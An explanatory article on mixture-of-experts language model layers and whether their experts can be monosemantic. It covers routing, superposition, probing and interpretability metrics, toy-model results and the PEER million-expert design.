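# Mixture-of-experts architectures designed for monosemantic experts

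## What is a mixture-of-experts layer, and what would a monosemantic expert be?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them run on any one input. Many of the largest language models now use this design because it lets a model store far more parameters than it uses at any moment. The design could also make models easier to interpret. If each expert dealt with one kind of input, and a person could name that kind, then a list of the experts that ran would partly explain what the model had done. Such an expert would be monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one concept. Some researchers have designed MoE models with this aim, and others have looked for monosemantic experts in models built purely for efficiency.

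### From tokens to experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space and otherwise two, "Har" and "vard". The model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters.

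A feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W₁ and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, giving a list of numbers h = σ(W₁x). A second matrix W₂ maps h back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. If σ is ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, each neuron is either off or on to some degree. A dense model runs all its neurons on every token.

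An MoE layer puts N feed-forward networks in place of the one and adds a router. The router multiplies x by a matrix of its own to get a score for each expert, keeps the k highest scores (top-k routing) and converts them into positive weights, the gates. The output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its gate. All the other experts have a gate of zero, so the computer can skip them.

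If a layer has four experts and k = 2, and the scores for some token are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, the router keeps the two highest-scoring experts, 1 and 3. The softmax function turns their scores into gates of 0.73 and 0.27 by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 3 outputs (0, 2), the layer adds (0.73, 0.54) to the residual stream. Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before dropping the lowest two, which would leave gates of 0.61 and 0.22. The next token has different scores, so a different pair may run. Routing sparsity, the fraction of experts that run on each token, is one half here. Real models run a smaller fraction. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examines models in which it ranges from a quarter in Mixtral-8x7B to about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

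*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), one of the two papers most responsible for this design, used separate experts to prevent interference. Neither paper was written to make networks readable. Interference occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and training on one overwrites what it learned for another; separate experts confine those changes. If the training error depends on the blended output of all the experts, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, and many of them end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's output with the target separately, weighting each comparison by the expert's gate, so each expert had to produce the whole answer. On a task with four vowels recorded from 75 speakers, one expert learned to separate one easily confused pair of vowels, and two others learned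 to separate the remaining pair. Training took about half as many passes through the data as it did for ordinary networks of similar size.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used experts in language models on a large scale to increase capacity. They built layers with up to thousands of experts and models with up to 137 billion parameters. A model with 4,096 experts, four of them active per input, had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 24% lower than that of models that used the same amount of computation without the extra experts. Their router tended to choose the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often, so they added a load-balancing loss, a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. They mention in a single sentence that the experts had specialized by syntax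 and meaning.

Their layer also went back to blending the experts' outputs. A modern MoE language model's training error depends on the final prediction, and the formula above doesn't require experts 1 and 3 to make sense separately. They may well split a job in a way that only works when both run.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being a verb. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across neurons, but the definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively favour defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

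Some features have a neuron to themselves, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells a reader very little about the input.

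The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature an almost perpendicular direction, though this causes small false readings, called interference. Interference does little harm when features are rare, since rare features seldom occur together. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in a real model, where three neurons in one layer each fire on the phrase "social security" and on many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations distinguishes "social security" from nearly everything else, so the model represents the phrase across several neurons rather than in any single one.

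Superposition and polysemanticity are different properties, though writers on MoE models often treat them as one. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) note in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that features can be orthogonal, with no interference, and still each be spread across many neurons, so that every neuron represents a mix of features. They state that they use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, so a result described that way doesn't show that individual neurons represent fewer features.

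Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models, though their argument leaves room for partial gains. Imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain about A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore predicts better, even though there is no superposition. The team had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still not cleanly monosemantic. The argument seems to apply to experts as well, perhaps with more force, because an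 expert that contains many neurons can distinguish A from B internally and so loses little by handling both.

Bricken and colleagues pursued an alternative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training penalizes the SAE for inaccurate reconstruction and for using too many entries at once. In their main example, the model's layer had 512 neurons and the dictionary had 4,096 entries, or latents. Many of the latents were much easier to describe than the neurons. The method leaves the original model unchanged but requires training the extra network. The latents are a description added afterwards, whereas experts are parts of the model itself.

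### Three claims about an expert

The hope that experts might be interpretable goes back to an argument by Elhage and colleagues. Neurons specific to German are not useful on French text, but a dense model computes them anyway, which makes it worthwhile for them to represent other features too. In an MoE model, neurons in experts that do not run use almost no computation, so the model can have separate neurons for separate features and should show less superposition. Elhage and colleagues offered this as a reason to think that competitive models without superposition were possible, but did not commit to MoE as the way to build them. Chaudhari and colleagues later found support for the prediction of less superposition in very small artificial networks.

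The need for an alternative to ordinary neurons is less clear now than it was in 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents for tracing a model's computations. An MoE design therefore has to beat a stronger baseline than its early advocates assumed.

The literature conflates three claims about what is monosemantic. The neuron-level claim is that each neuron inside an expert responds to one concept. The expert-level claim is that the expert as a whole does one job. The routing-level claim is that the router chooses the expert by a single criterion, so a reader can infer something about the token from the choice alone.

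None of these claims implies another. An expert could have a thousand neurons that each respond to one thing, such as Korean or HTTP requests, and so satisfy the neuron-level claim without doing any single job. An expert that only closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, could do so through neurons that make no sense individually. The router might also send tokens to that expert for two unrelated reasons, with the expert adding almost nothing to the tokens sent for one of them. Because a selected expert's output may be close to zero, Herbst and colleagues measure its activity on a token by multiplying the gate by the length of the expert's output vector. The neuron-level and expert-level claims are the same only when an expert is a single neuron, as in the most finely divided designs.

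*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) illustrates the expert-level claim in isolation, in an image classifier. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. The experiment removed an expert and checked which image classes the model then got wrong. By this definition, removing a perfectly monosemantic expert would eliminate accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged. The average expert came steadily closer to that as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. The experiment did not cover the neurons inside an expert or why an expert received its inputs.

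Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, doubt that a standard MoE layer ensures either of the other two. Each expert is still a dense network, so its neurons can be polysemantic. Training optimizes the router only for performance, so its scores need not follow any property a person would recognize.

Herbst and colleagues connect the claims by arguing that if an expert's neurons mostly have one concept each, and the router sends the expert only a coherent family of tokens, then the expert as a whole should carry out some recognizable task. That is a sensible expectation, but it assumes the routing-level claim, and they go on to test whole experts separately. Their measurements also depend on routing, because they examine an expert's neurons only on tokens the router sent there. A neuron that would respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests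 looks monosemantic if no HTTP request ever reaches it. For someone interpreting the model, this may be just as good as a neuron that is monosemantic on all tokens, as long as the router behaves the same way, but the neuron looks monosemantic only because of the routing.

### How researchers measure it

One of two measures that recur in this literature is k-sparse probing. It starts with a concept, such as "this token is part of some Python code", and a set of tokens labeled for whether the concept applies. For each neuron, the researcher computes the average activation on the positive tokens and on the negative ones, then keeps the k neurons with the largest difference. A simple linear classifier learns to predict the label from those k neurons alone. The researcher then measures its F1 score on unseen tokens, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of its positive answers are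 right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds). If k = 1 does about as well as k = 64, one neuron is enough to detect the concept, while a score that climbs only as k grows means the network has spread the concept across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method on dense models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Herbst and colleagues applied it to 58 concepts in 12 models, dense and MoE, and for each concept kept the best result from any layer and any expert.

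Probing starts from the concept and finds a neuron, while monosemanticity is a claim about everything the neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues ran into this repeatedly. They found individual neurons that detected compound terms such as "prime factors" almost perfectly on the probing data, and then saw the same neurons fire on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider body of text. Another neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of research-paper titles, yet such titles accounted for less than half of its activations. (The others were section titles, so in this case the concept was too narrow and the neuron was arguably fine.)

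A poor score at k = 1 is ambiguous too. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three clean neurons, one each for "alive", "female" and "plays soccer". The probe would fail with one neuron and succeed with three, a pattern that superposition can also produce. Probing also doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. And when researchers score each model by its best neuron, a model with more neurons has an advantage because there are more to choose from.

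The automated interpretability score works in the other direction, from the unit to a description. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of when a GPT-2 neuron is active. GPT-4 then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations on passages of text, and the score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 reached 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may be polysemantic or may represent one thing that people have no word for.

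High scores are also hard to interpret. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) wrote new sentences to test 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They found that 64% of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and half of those that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. Across the 300 neurons, the original score had almost no correlation with how well the explanation did in the new test (−0.1).

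This is because the original score used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The random passages reveal the error only if at least one contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about half a percent. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between inputs to test whether the model's behavior changed as the explanations implied, and found no evidence that it did.

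Herbst and colleagues adapt the score to whole experts. One language model writes a label from the 20 passages on which the expert was most active, and another uses the label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts in the same layer were active. The score still depends on peak activity. Elhage and colleagues found that in their small networks, many neurons' strongest activations came almost entirely from one main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mixture. If experts are similar, a label can accurately describe an expert's peak activity and still miss much of what it does on the other tokens it receives.

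## Does sparse routing reduce superposition?

The argument for expecting less superposition in MoE models starts from why dense models use it. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and its transpose restores it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned constants. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i.

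Storing one more feature reduces the error on that feature but causes interference once the features outnumber the dimensions. A network with one dimension can store two features by placing one at +1 and the other at −1, an arrangement known as an antipodal pair. When only the first is active, the reading for the second is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error. Errors arise only when both are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs if the features are independent and each occurs in 1% of inputs.

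Rare features can therefore share a dimension with little increase in loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since made this more rigorous by giving upper and lower bounds on the loss that are tight when features are very rare. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same link between rarity and superposition in a toy model that computes with its features instead of compressing them.

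### What a neuron costs

If features A and B each occur on 1% of tokens, two dedicated neurons in a dense layer need twice as much compute as one shared neuron, even though each is inactive on 99% of tokens.

If a neuron used compute only when it was active, the shared neuron would run on about 2% of tokens and the two dedicated neurons on 1% each. Sharing would therefore save almost no compute. It would reduce the total only on the one token in 10,000 that contains both A and B, and there the shared neuron would confuse them anyway. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a limiting case that is probably too optimistic. Their preliminary calculations suggested that superposition is not the best arrangement in that limit, although it approaches dedicated dimensions in efficiency.

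A real MoE layer falls between the two cases. If a tenth of its neurons run on each token, it can hold ten times as many neurons as a dense layer for roughly the same computation. But the neurons switch on and off in blocks, so there is still a weaker incentive for features to share neurons within each expert. Suppose the router sends an expert 5% of all tokens, including every token that contains A or B. Each feature now occurs on 20% of the tokens the expert receives. If the features are still independent within the expert, they occur together on 4% of those tokens, which makes sharing a neuron far more damaging than before. Features that remain rare within their expert can still share neurons with little interference. The argument therefore predicts that superposition will decrease but not disappear, assuming the router sorts tokens by the features they contain.

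In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested one step of this reasoning in dense networks: that adding neurons yields more monosemantic ones. Their data had 512 features, about eight of them active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons was trained to recover them. They then presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total activation. As they added neurons, the loss fell until there was about one neuron per feature. After that, the loss barely improved, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising.

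Having more neurons than features did not guarantee that the neurons would be monosemantic. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one of the most monosemantic networks, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Training produced such networks far more reliably when every neuron started with a negative bias, so that only a strong input could activate it. Even then, about 65 highly polysemantic neurons remained, adding a small correction to nearly every feature. Minimizing the loss alone may therefore not favor interpretable networks.

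Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for the extra neurons by deleting connections at random before training. This raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better with the same computation. They left finding neurons that need less computation as an open problem. An MoE layer is a natural candidate because its router selects what to skip for each input, rather than removing the same connections every time.

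### The toy model with experts

Chaudhari and colleagues added a router to the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Each of the E experts has its own matrix Wᵉ with m hidden dimensions and separately reconstructs the input x. The router takes x directly as its input and selects k experts, whose gate values sum to 1.

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they took over a quantity called feature dimensionality, which they calculate within each expert:

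Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator is about 1 if the network stores the feature fully and 0 if the network doesn't store it at all. The denominator counts how many features, including feature i, share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features spaced at 120 degrees in a plane score 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each. These three scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions in a plane, which indicates efficient packing. Both the dense and the MoE models passed this test.

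Their overall measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension. For a dense model this is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared entries of W and roughly equals the number of stored features. A value above 1 means superposition. For an MoE they average over experts:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

where pₑ reflects how much the model uses expert e. They compared four models on 100 equally important features, giving each model 20 hidden dimensions in total.

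| Model | Dimensions per expert (m) | Experts run (k) | Share of experts run | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% | 5 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension. The MoE models stayed near 1, and the figure fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser networks, meaning those that run a smaller share of their experts, are more monosemantic. But that share hardly changed across the three MoE models, as the table shows. The models differed in the number of experts, the size of each and the number that ran, so granularity (active parameters divided by the size of one expert) rose from 1 to 2 to 5. If the trend is real, it is evidence for many small experts, but it doesn't test the effect of sparser routing. Small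 experts may also have less superposition because one dimension offers fewer ways to pack features than twenty do. Dense models with one, two or five dimensions would have controlled for this, but the comparison included only a 20-dimensional one.

The formula is also ambiguous, because the paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average gate, which differ when k is above 1. Suppose 20 one-dimensional experts each store one feature at full strength, and five run on each input, all equally often. Each expert runs with probability 0.25, and the formula gives 1, the right answer. The average gate is only 0.05, because the gates sum to 1, so using it gives 0.2, which is the right answer divided by k. The two readings agree for the four-expert model, where k = 1, so its lower score than the dense model's doesn't depend on which one the researchers used. The further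 decline at 10 and 20 experts might be an artifact of dividing by k.

The measure also treats each expert in isolation. When five experts run together, their hidden values form a longer list, and the model could store a feature as a pattern across that list, as dense layers do across neurons. Adding up the squared entries of each matrix would not reveal such a pattern. This problem does not arise with k = 1, since only one expert contributes to the output and features stored in different experts cannot interfere.

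The dense model reconstructed its input better at every level of sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This counts against the paper's suggestion that interpretability need not reduce performance. But the comparison disadvantaged the MoE models, which had as many hidden dimensions as the dense model but used at most a quarter of them on any input. The paper's argument about performance concerns models that use equal computation and differ in how much they store.

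### The missing phase changes

Elhage and colleagues varied how rare features were and how important one feature was relative to the rest. They found that trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring that feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. They confirmed the abrupt change for two features in one dimension by calculating the loss of each arrangement. The sharp boundary gave them some hope that a designer might be able to push a model out of superposition completely.

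Chaudhari and colleagues looked for the same boundaries in MoE models with two or three features, one or two dimensions per expert and one expert active at a time. When the model had only one expert, which amounts to a dense model, the boundaries appeared. With two or three experts, the transitions were more gradual and most experts had less superposition. In several set-ups, neighboring settings gave a mix of different outcomes when sparsity was between about 0.48 and 0.7.

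This experiment varies routing sparsity, from using all experts to using a third of them, but total storage grows at the same time. Three one-dimensional experts have three dimensions in total, one for each of the three features, so a fall in superposition is unsurprising. The result is consistent with the argument that sparse routing adds storage without adding active parameters, but it doesn't show that routing reduces superposition in any other way.

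The gradual transitions are harder to interpret. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the original diagrams record the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best available. This concern applies even more strongly here, because Chaudhari and colleagues kept the best of ten trained models for each setting and still saw results vary more as they added experts, which they attributed to unstable training. Failed optimization could be part of why the transitions look gradual.

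### Low interference and readable neurons

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean low interference, and their autoencoder could not have tested the neuron-level claim. Its output depends on W only through the product WᵀW. Rotating the hidden space leaves that product and every measure described above unchanged, but it changes the mixture of features each hidden unit responds to. Nothing in training encourages a feature to line up with a unit. One-dimensional experts are an exception, because they have nothing to rotate. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues apply a ReLU to each hidden unit, so it does make sense to ask what their individual neurons respond to.

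Removing superposition would also leave other causes of polysemantic neurons in place. Shi and colleagues describe one that operates even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights happen to favor the same neuron for several features, and training never separates them. Another cause is that polysemantic neurons can lower the loss, though Bricken and colleagues limited that argument to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. They noted that under squared error, a monosemantic solution may be as good as a polysemantic one, and is sometimes better. Both sets of toy experiments used squared error, so they may make clean representations look easier to obtain than they are in language models.

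In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense and an MoE language model on about a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and simple stories. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters. The researchers then trained a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one common dictionary, on the output of the third layer. It found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE.

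The researchers interpret the MoE's smaller number of features as a sign of more specialized representations. It could equally mean that the MoE represents less, though the earlier argument would not predict that for a model with more storage. The MoE's own features were also active more often than the shared ones, whereas a specialized feature would normally be active less often. The categories are rough, since some features counted as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The researchers did not examine what the features meant, and a count of features doesn't measure how much they overlap. Herbst and colleagues provide better support for the prediction, having found in larger models that single-neuron probes do better in MoE experts than in dense layers.

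### An expert for every combination

Even if interference is low on average, a particular expert may represent nothing cleanly. Chaudhari and colleagues examined this in models with 20 features and four experts by setting the router's initial weights so that each expert began with certain features assigned to it. When an expert began with one important feature, it ended up representing that feature cleanly and no other. With five randomly chosen features, it kept only the most important one or few. When the first expert began with the five most important features of all, it represented four of them cleanly, and the other three experts represented none of theirs. When all features were equally important, every expert stored everything in superposition, though with somewhat less overlap for the features it had started with. The stated sparsity for these runs is 0.1, which would make each feature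 present in 90% of inputs, and even dense models have little superposition when features are that common. The 0.1 may be a mistake for 0.9.

They then trained 100 larger models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions, from ordinary random starting weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more. The average was 0.7 clean features per ten-dimensional expert. Assigning features to experts at the start raised the average only to about 1.0, and 335 experts still had none.

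When a randomly initialized expert represented one feature cleanly, the router chose that expert 67% of the time if the feature was the only one present. If other features were also present, the router chose it 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for an average expert on any input. Most inputs that contained the feature therefore went to an expert that did not represent it cleanly.

This happens because only one expert runs, and it has to reconstruct the whole input, including features that another expert represents better. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction that avoids the problem. It assumes that at most *a* features are active at once and that each expert has at least *a* dimensions. There is one expert for every possible set of *a* features, and each feature in the set gets its own dimension. The router sends each input to an expert whose set contains all the input's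 active features, and that expert reconstructs the input without interference. A simple linear router could do this by scoring each expert with the sum of the values of the features in its set, but it would need to read every feature separately, as the toy router does. In a language model, the router reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap.

Training produced something similar in the smallest case, which had two features and three experts. The best of three models used one expert when only the first feature was active, another when only the second was, and the third when both were. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a model that sent every input to one expert.

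The construction needs too many experts, one for each way to choose *a* features from *n*. With 100 features, it needs 4,950 experts if two can be active at once, 161,700 if three can, 75,287,520 if five can, and more than 17 trillion if ten can. For the data that Jermyn and colleagues used, with 512 features and about eight active at a time, it would need roughly 10¹⁷ experts. In the five-feature case, the experts would have about 376 million dimensions in total, although 100 dimensions are enough to store 100 features without overlap. If all combinations were equally common, each expert would see one input in 75 million, far too few to learn from. Each expert would also hold five features that may be unrelated, so it would not do a single job. *RouterInterp*, a study of routing, proposes that the experts of real MoE models are mixed in this way, each covering several separate fine-grained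 features.

The number of experts grows so quickly because a single expert has to cover everything in the input. If five experts could run together, one for each active feature, 100 one-dimensional experts would be enough, provided they compensated for the gates, which would shrink each restored value. The number of experts would then grow in proportion to the number of features. A language model would still need a very large number of experts, and a standard router has to score every one of them on every token.

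## How can a model choose among a million tiny experts?

A standard router scores every expert, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of experts. In a model whose residual stream has 1,024 entries, a layer might have 1,048,576 single-neuron experts and run 128 of them on each token. Running those 128 takes about 262,000 multiplications. Scoring all the experts takes about 1.07 billion, roughly 4,000 times as many, so nearly all the computation would go into choosing experts.

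In *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind introduced PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), a layer that made pools of a million experts practical by using a fast search instead of scanning every expert. The paper's author knew of only one earlier design with more than ten thousand experts, and it used a fixed rule instead of a learned router to assign tokens to experts.

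### Product keys

PEER takes its search method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019). Each expert has a vector called a key. A small query network converts the token's vector into a query, and the expert's score is the inner product of the query and its key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The model stores the keys as two lists of sub-keys, which are vectors half as long as a key. Each pairing of a sub-key from the first list with one from the second forms one expert's key, so two lists of 1,024 sub-keys give 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 experts.

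To find the best k experts, the layer splits the query in half and scores the first half against one list of sub-keys and the second half against the other. It keeps the k best sub-keys from each list, which leaves k² pairs. The score of a pair is the sum of its two sub-key scores, because the inner product of two vectors equals the sum of the inner products of their halves. The layer computes these k² sums and keeps the k highest.

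Suppose there are 16 experts and k = 2. The sub-keys in the first list score 3, 1, 0 and 2, and those in the second list score 1, 4, 2 and 0. The scores of all 16 experts would be:

| First list ↓ / second list → | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| **1** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 3 | **6** | 4 | 2 |

The search keeps 3 and 2 from the first list and 4 and 2 from the second. It computes four sums (7, 5, 6 and 4) and selects the experts that score 7 and 6. These are the two highest scores in the table, although the search never calculated the other 12. A softmax then turns the two scores into gates, as in a standard MoE layer.

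Ties aside, the search always finds the true top k experts. Suppose an expert's first sub-key is not among the k best in its list. Then at least k sub-keys in that list score higher, and pairing each of them with the expert's second sub-key gives at least k experts with higher totals, so the original expert is not in the top k. The same reasoning applies to the second list.

A full scan of 1,048,576 experts computes one inner product for each. Product keys require 2,048 inner products of half the length, equivalent to 1,024 full-length ones, plus 256 additions if k = 16. This reduces the computation about a thousandfold, and the keys take up about a thousandth of the storage. When Lample and colleagues timed a small language model with a pool of about a million entries, it processed 35,700 words per second with product keys and 1,200 with ordinary keys.

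The grid structure restricts which experts can run together. The million scores come from only 2,048 numbers, and experts in the same row or column share one of their two sub-keys. When k = 2, the two selected experts always share a sub-key, as they do in the example. With a larger k, if one search selects two experts with no sub-key in common, it must also select at least one expert that combines a sub-key from each. An expert can therefore run partly because of its position in the grid, which makes it harder to infer the token's content from the router's choice.

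This restriction did not seem to hurt performance. With about 147,000 entries, the largest pool for which Lample and colleagues trained both versions, the model with product keys had a perplexity of 20.7, compared with 22.1 for the model with ordinary keys. It also used 99.6% of its entries, while the model with ordinary keys used 10.1%.

### Experts with one neuron

Expert i in PEER computes

eᵢ(x) = σ(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

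where uᵢ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the token and vᵢ is the direction in which it writes to the residual stream. The memory layer of Lample and colleagues stored only vᵢ, so apart from the gate, an entry added the same vector for every token that retrieved it. PEER's extra vector makes the output depend on the token but doubles the number of parameters per key.

One neuron can do little alone, so PEER runs several searches in parallel, which is called multi-head retrieval. Each of h heads has its own query network and retrieves k experts, while all the heads share the same keys and experts. The layer adds up the outputs of the retrieved experts. If each head retrieves a single expert with a gate of 1, the output is the sum of σ(uᵢ · x)vᵢ over h experts, which is the formula for an ordinary feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), with h neurons. When k is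 larger, the gates also rescale the neurons.

PEER therefore assembles a small MLP for each token from a shared pool of neurons. The main experiments used eight heads and 16 single-neuron experts per head, for a total of 128 neurons per token. Two tokens can share some of these neurons and differ in the rest, whereas a standard MoE layer switches neurons on and off in blocks.

### The scaling law behind small experts

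The motivation for using such small experts was a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran more than 100 experiments and arrived at

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the granularity. The other letters are fitted constants, including g = 2.1, a = 18.1 and γ = 0.58. Raising G lowers the predicted loss. For a fixed number of active parameters, a higher G means smaller experts, and the smallest possible expert is a single neuron.

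The constants also imply diminishing returns. Going from G = 1 to G = 16 reduces the middle term of the formula by about 8%. Going from 16 to 128, PEER's granularity, reduces it by less than another 2%, and any further increase would reduce it by less than 1%. The figure for 128 is an extrapolation, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to values between 1 and 16. In a small model with a granularity of 64, performance declined. They saw this most clearly when the router had more parameters than the experts it activated. They suggested that a different routing algorithm might help, and product keys are one such algorithm.

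### How well PEER predicts text

The PEER experiments compared several designs at two training budgets, 6 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs). In an isoFLOP comparison, larger models train on fewer tokens so that every model uses the same total computation, and each design is represented by its best model size. The sparse models differed from the dense ones only in the middle block, where a PEER layer, a product-key memory or a standard MoE layer with 128 full-size experts replaced the feed-forward layer. The table gives perplexities on two text datasets, C4 (which was also the training data) and the Pile.

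| Design | C4, smaller budget | C4, larger budget | Pile, smaller budget | Pile, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 | 24.55 | 18.19 |
| MoE, 128 experts | 21.41 | 17.12 | 23.26 | 17.41 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 | 20.49 | 16.34 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 | 19.01 | 14.99 |

PEER also had the lowest perplexity on the three other collections. With the number of active experts fixed at 128, increasing the pool from 16,384 to 1,048,576 experts lowered perplexity on C4 from 23.47 to 20.64. None of the baselines had experts of intermediate size, so the results don't show that experts need to be as small as one neuron.

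In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) trained their own PEER models with about 590,000 experts. With a base model of 1.3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, PEER scored 42.5 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, against 32.6 for the dense model and 31.5 for an MoE model with a similar number of parameters. A plain memory layer scored 39.5 and their improved version 42.9, so PEER's advantage over memory layers was less clear than its advantage over the MoE model's coarse experts.

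Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, report that PEER takes much longer to run than their own design, even when both perform the same number of operations. Their router still scores every expert, but it first compresses the token's vector, typically to 64 numbers. In one timing test, a layer with 4,096 experts ran faster than a standard layer with 512. However, they trained models with fewer than 9,000 experts per layer, and the computation their router needs grows in proportion to the number of experts, so it may not be the better choice for a million.

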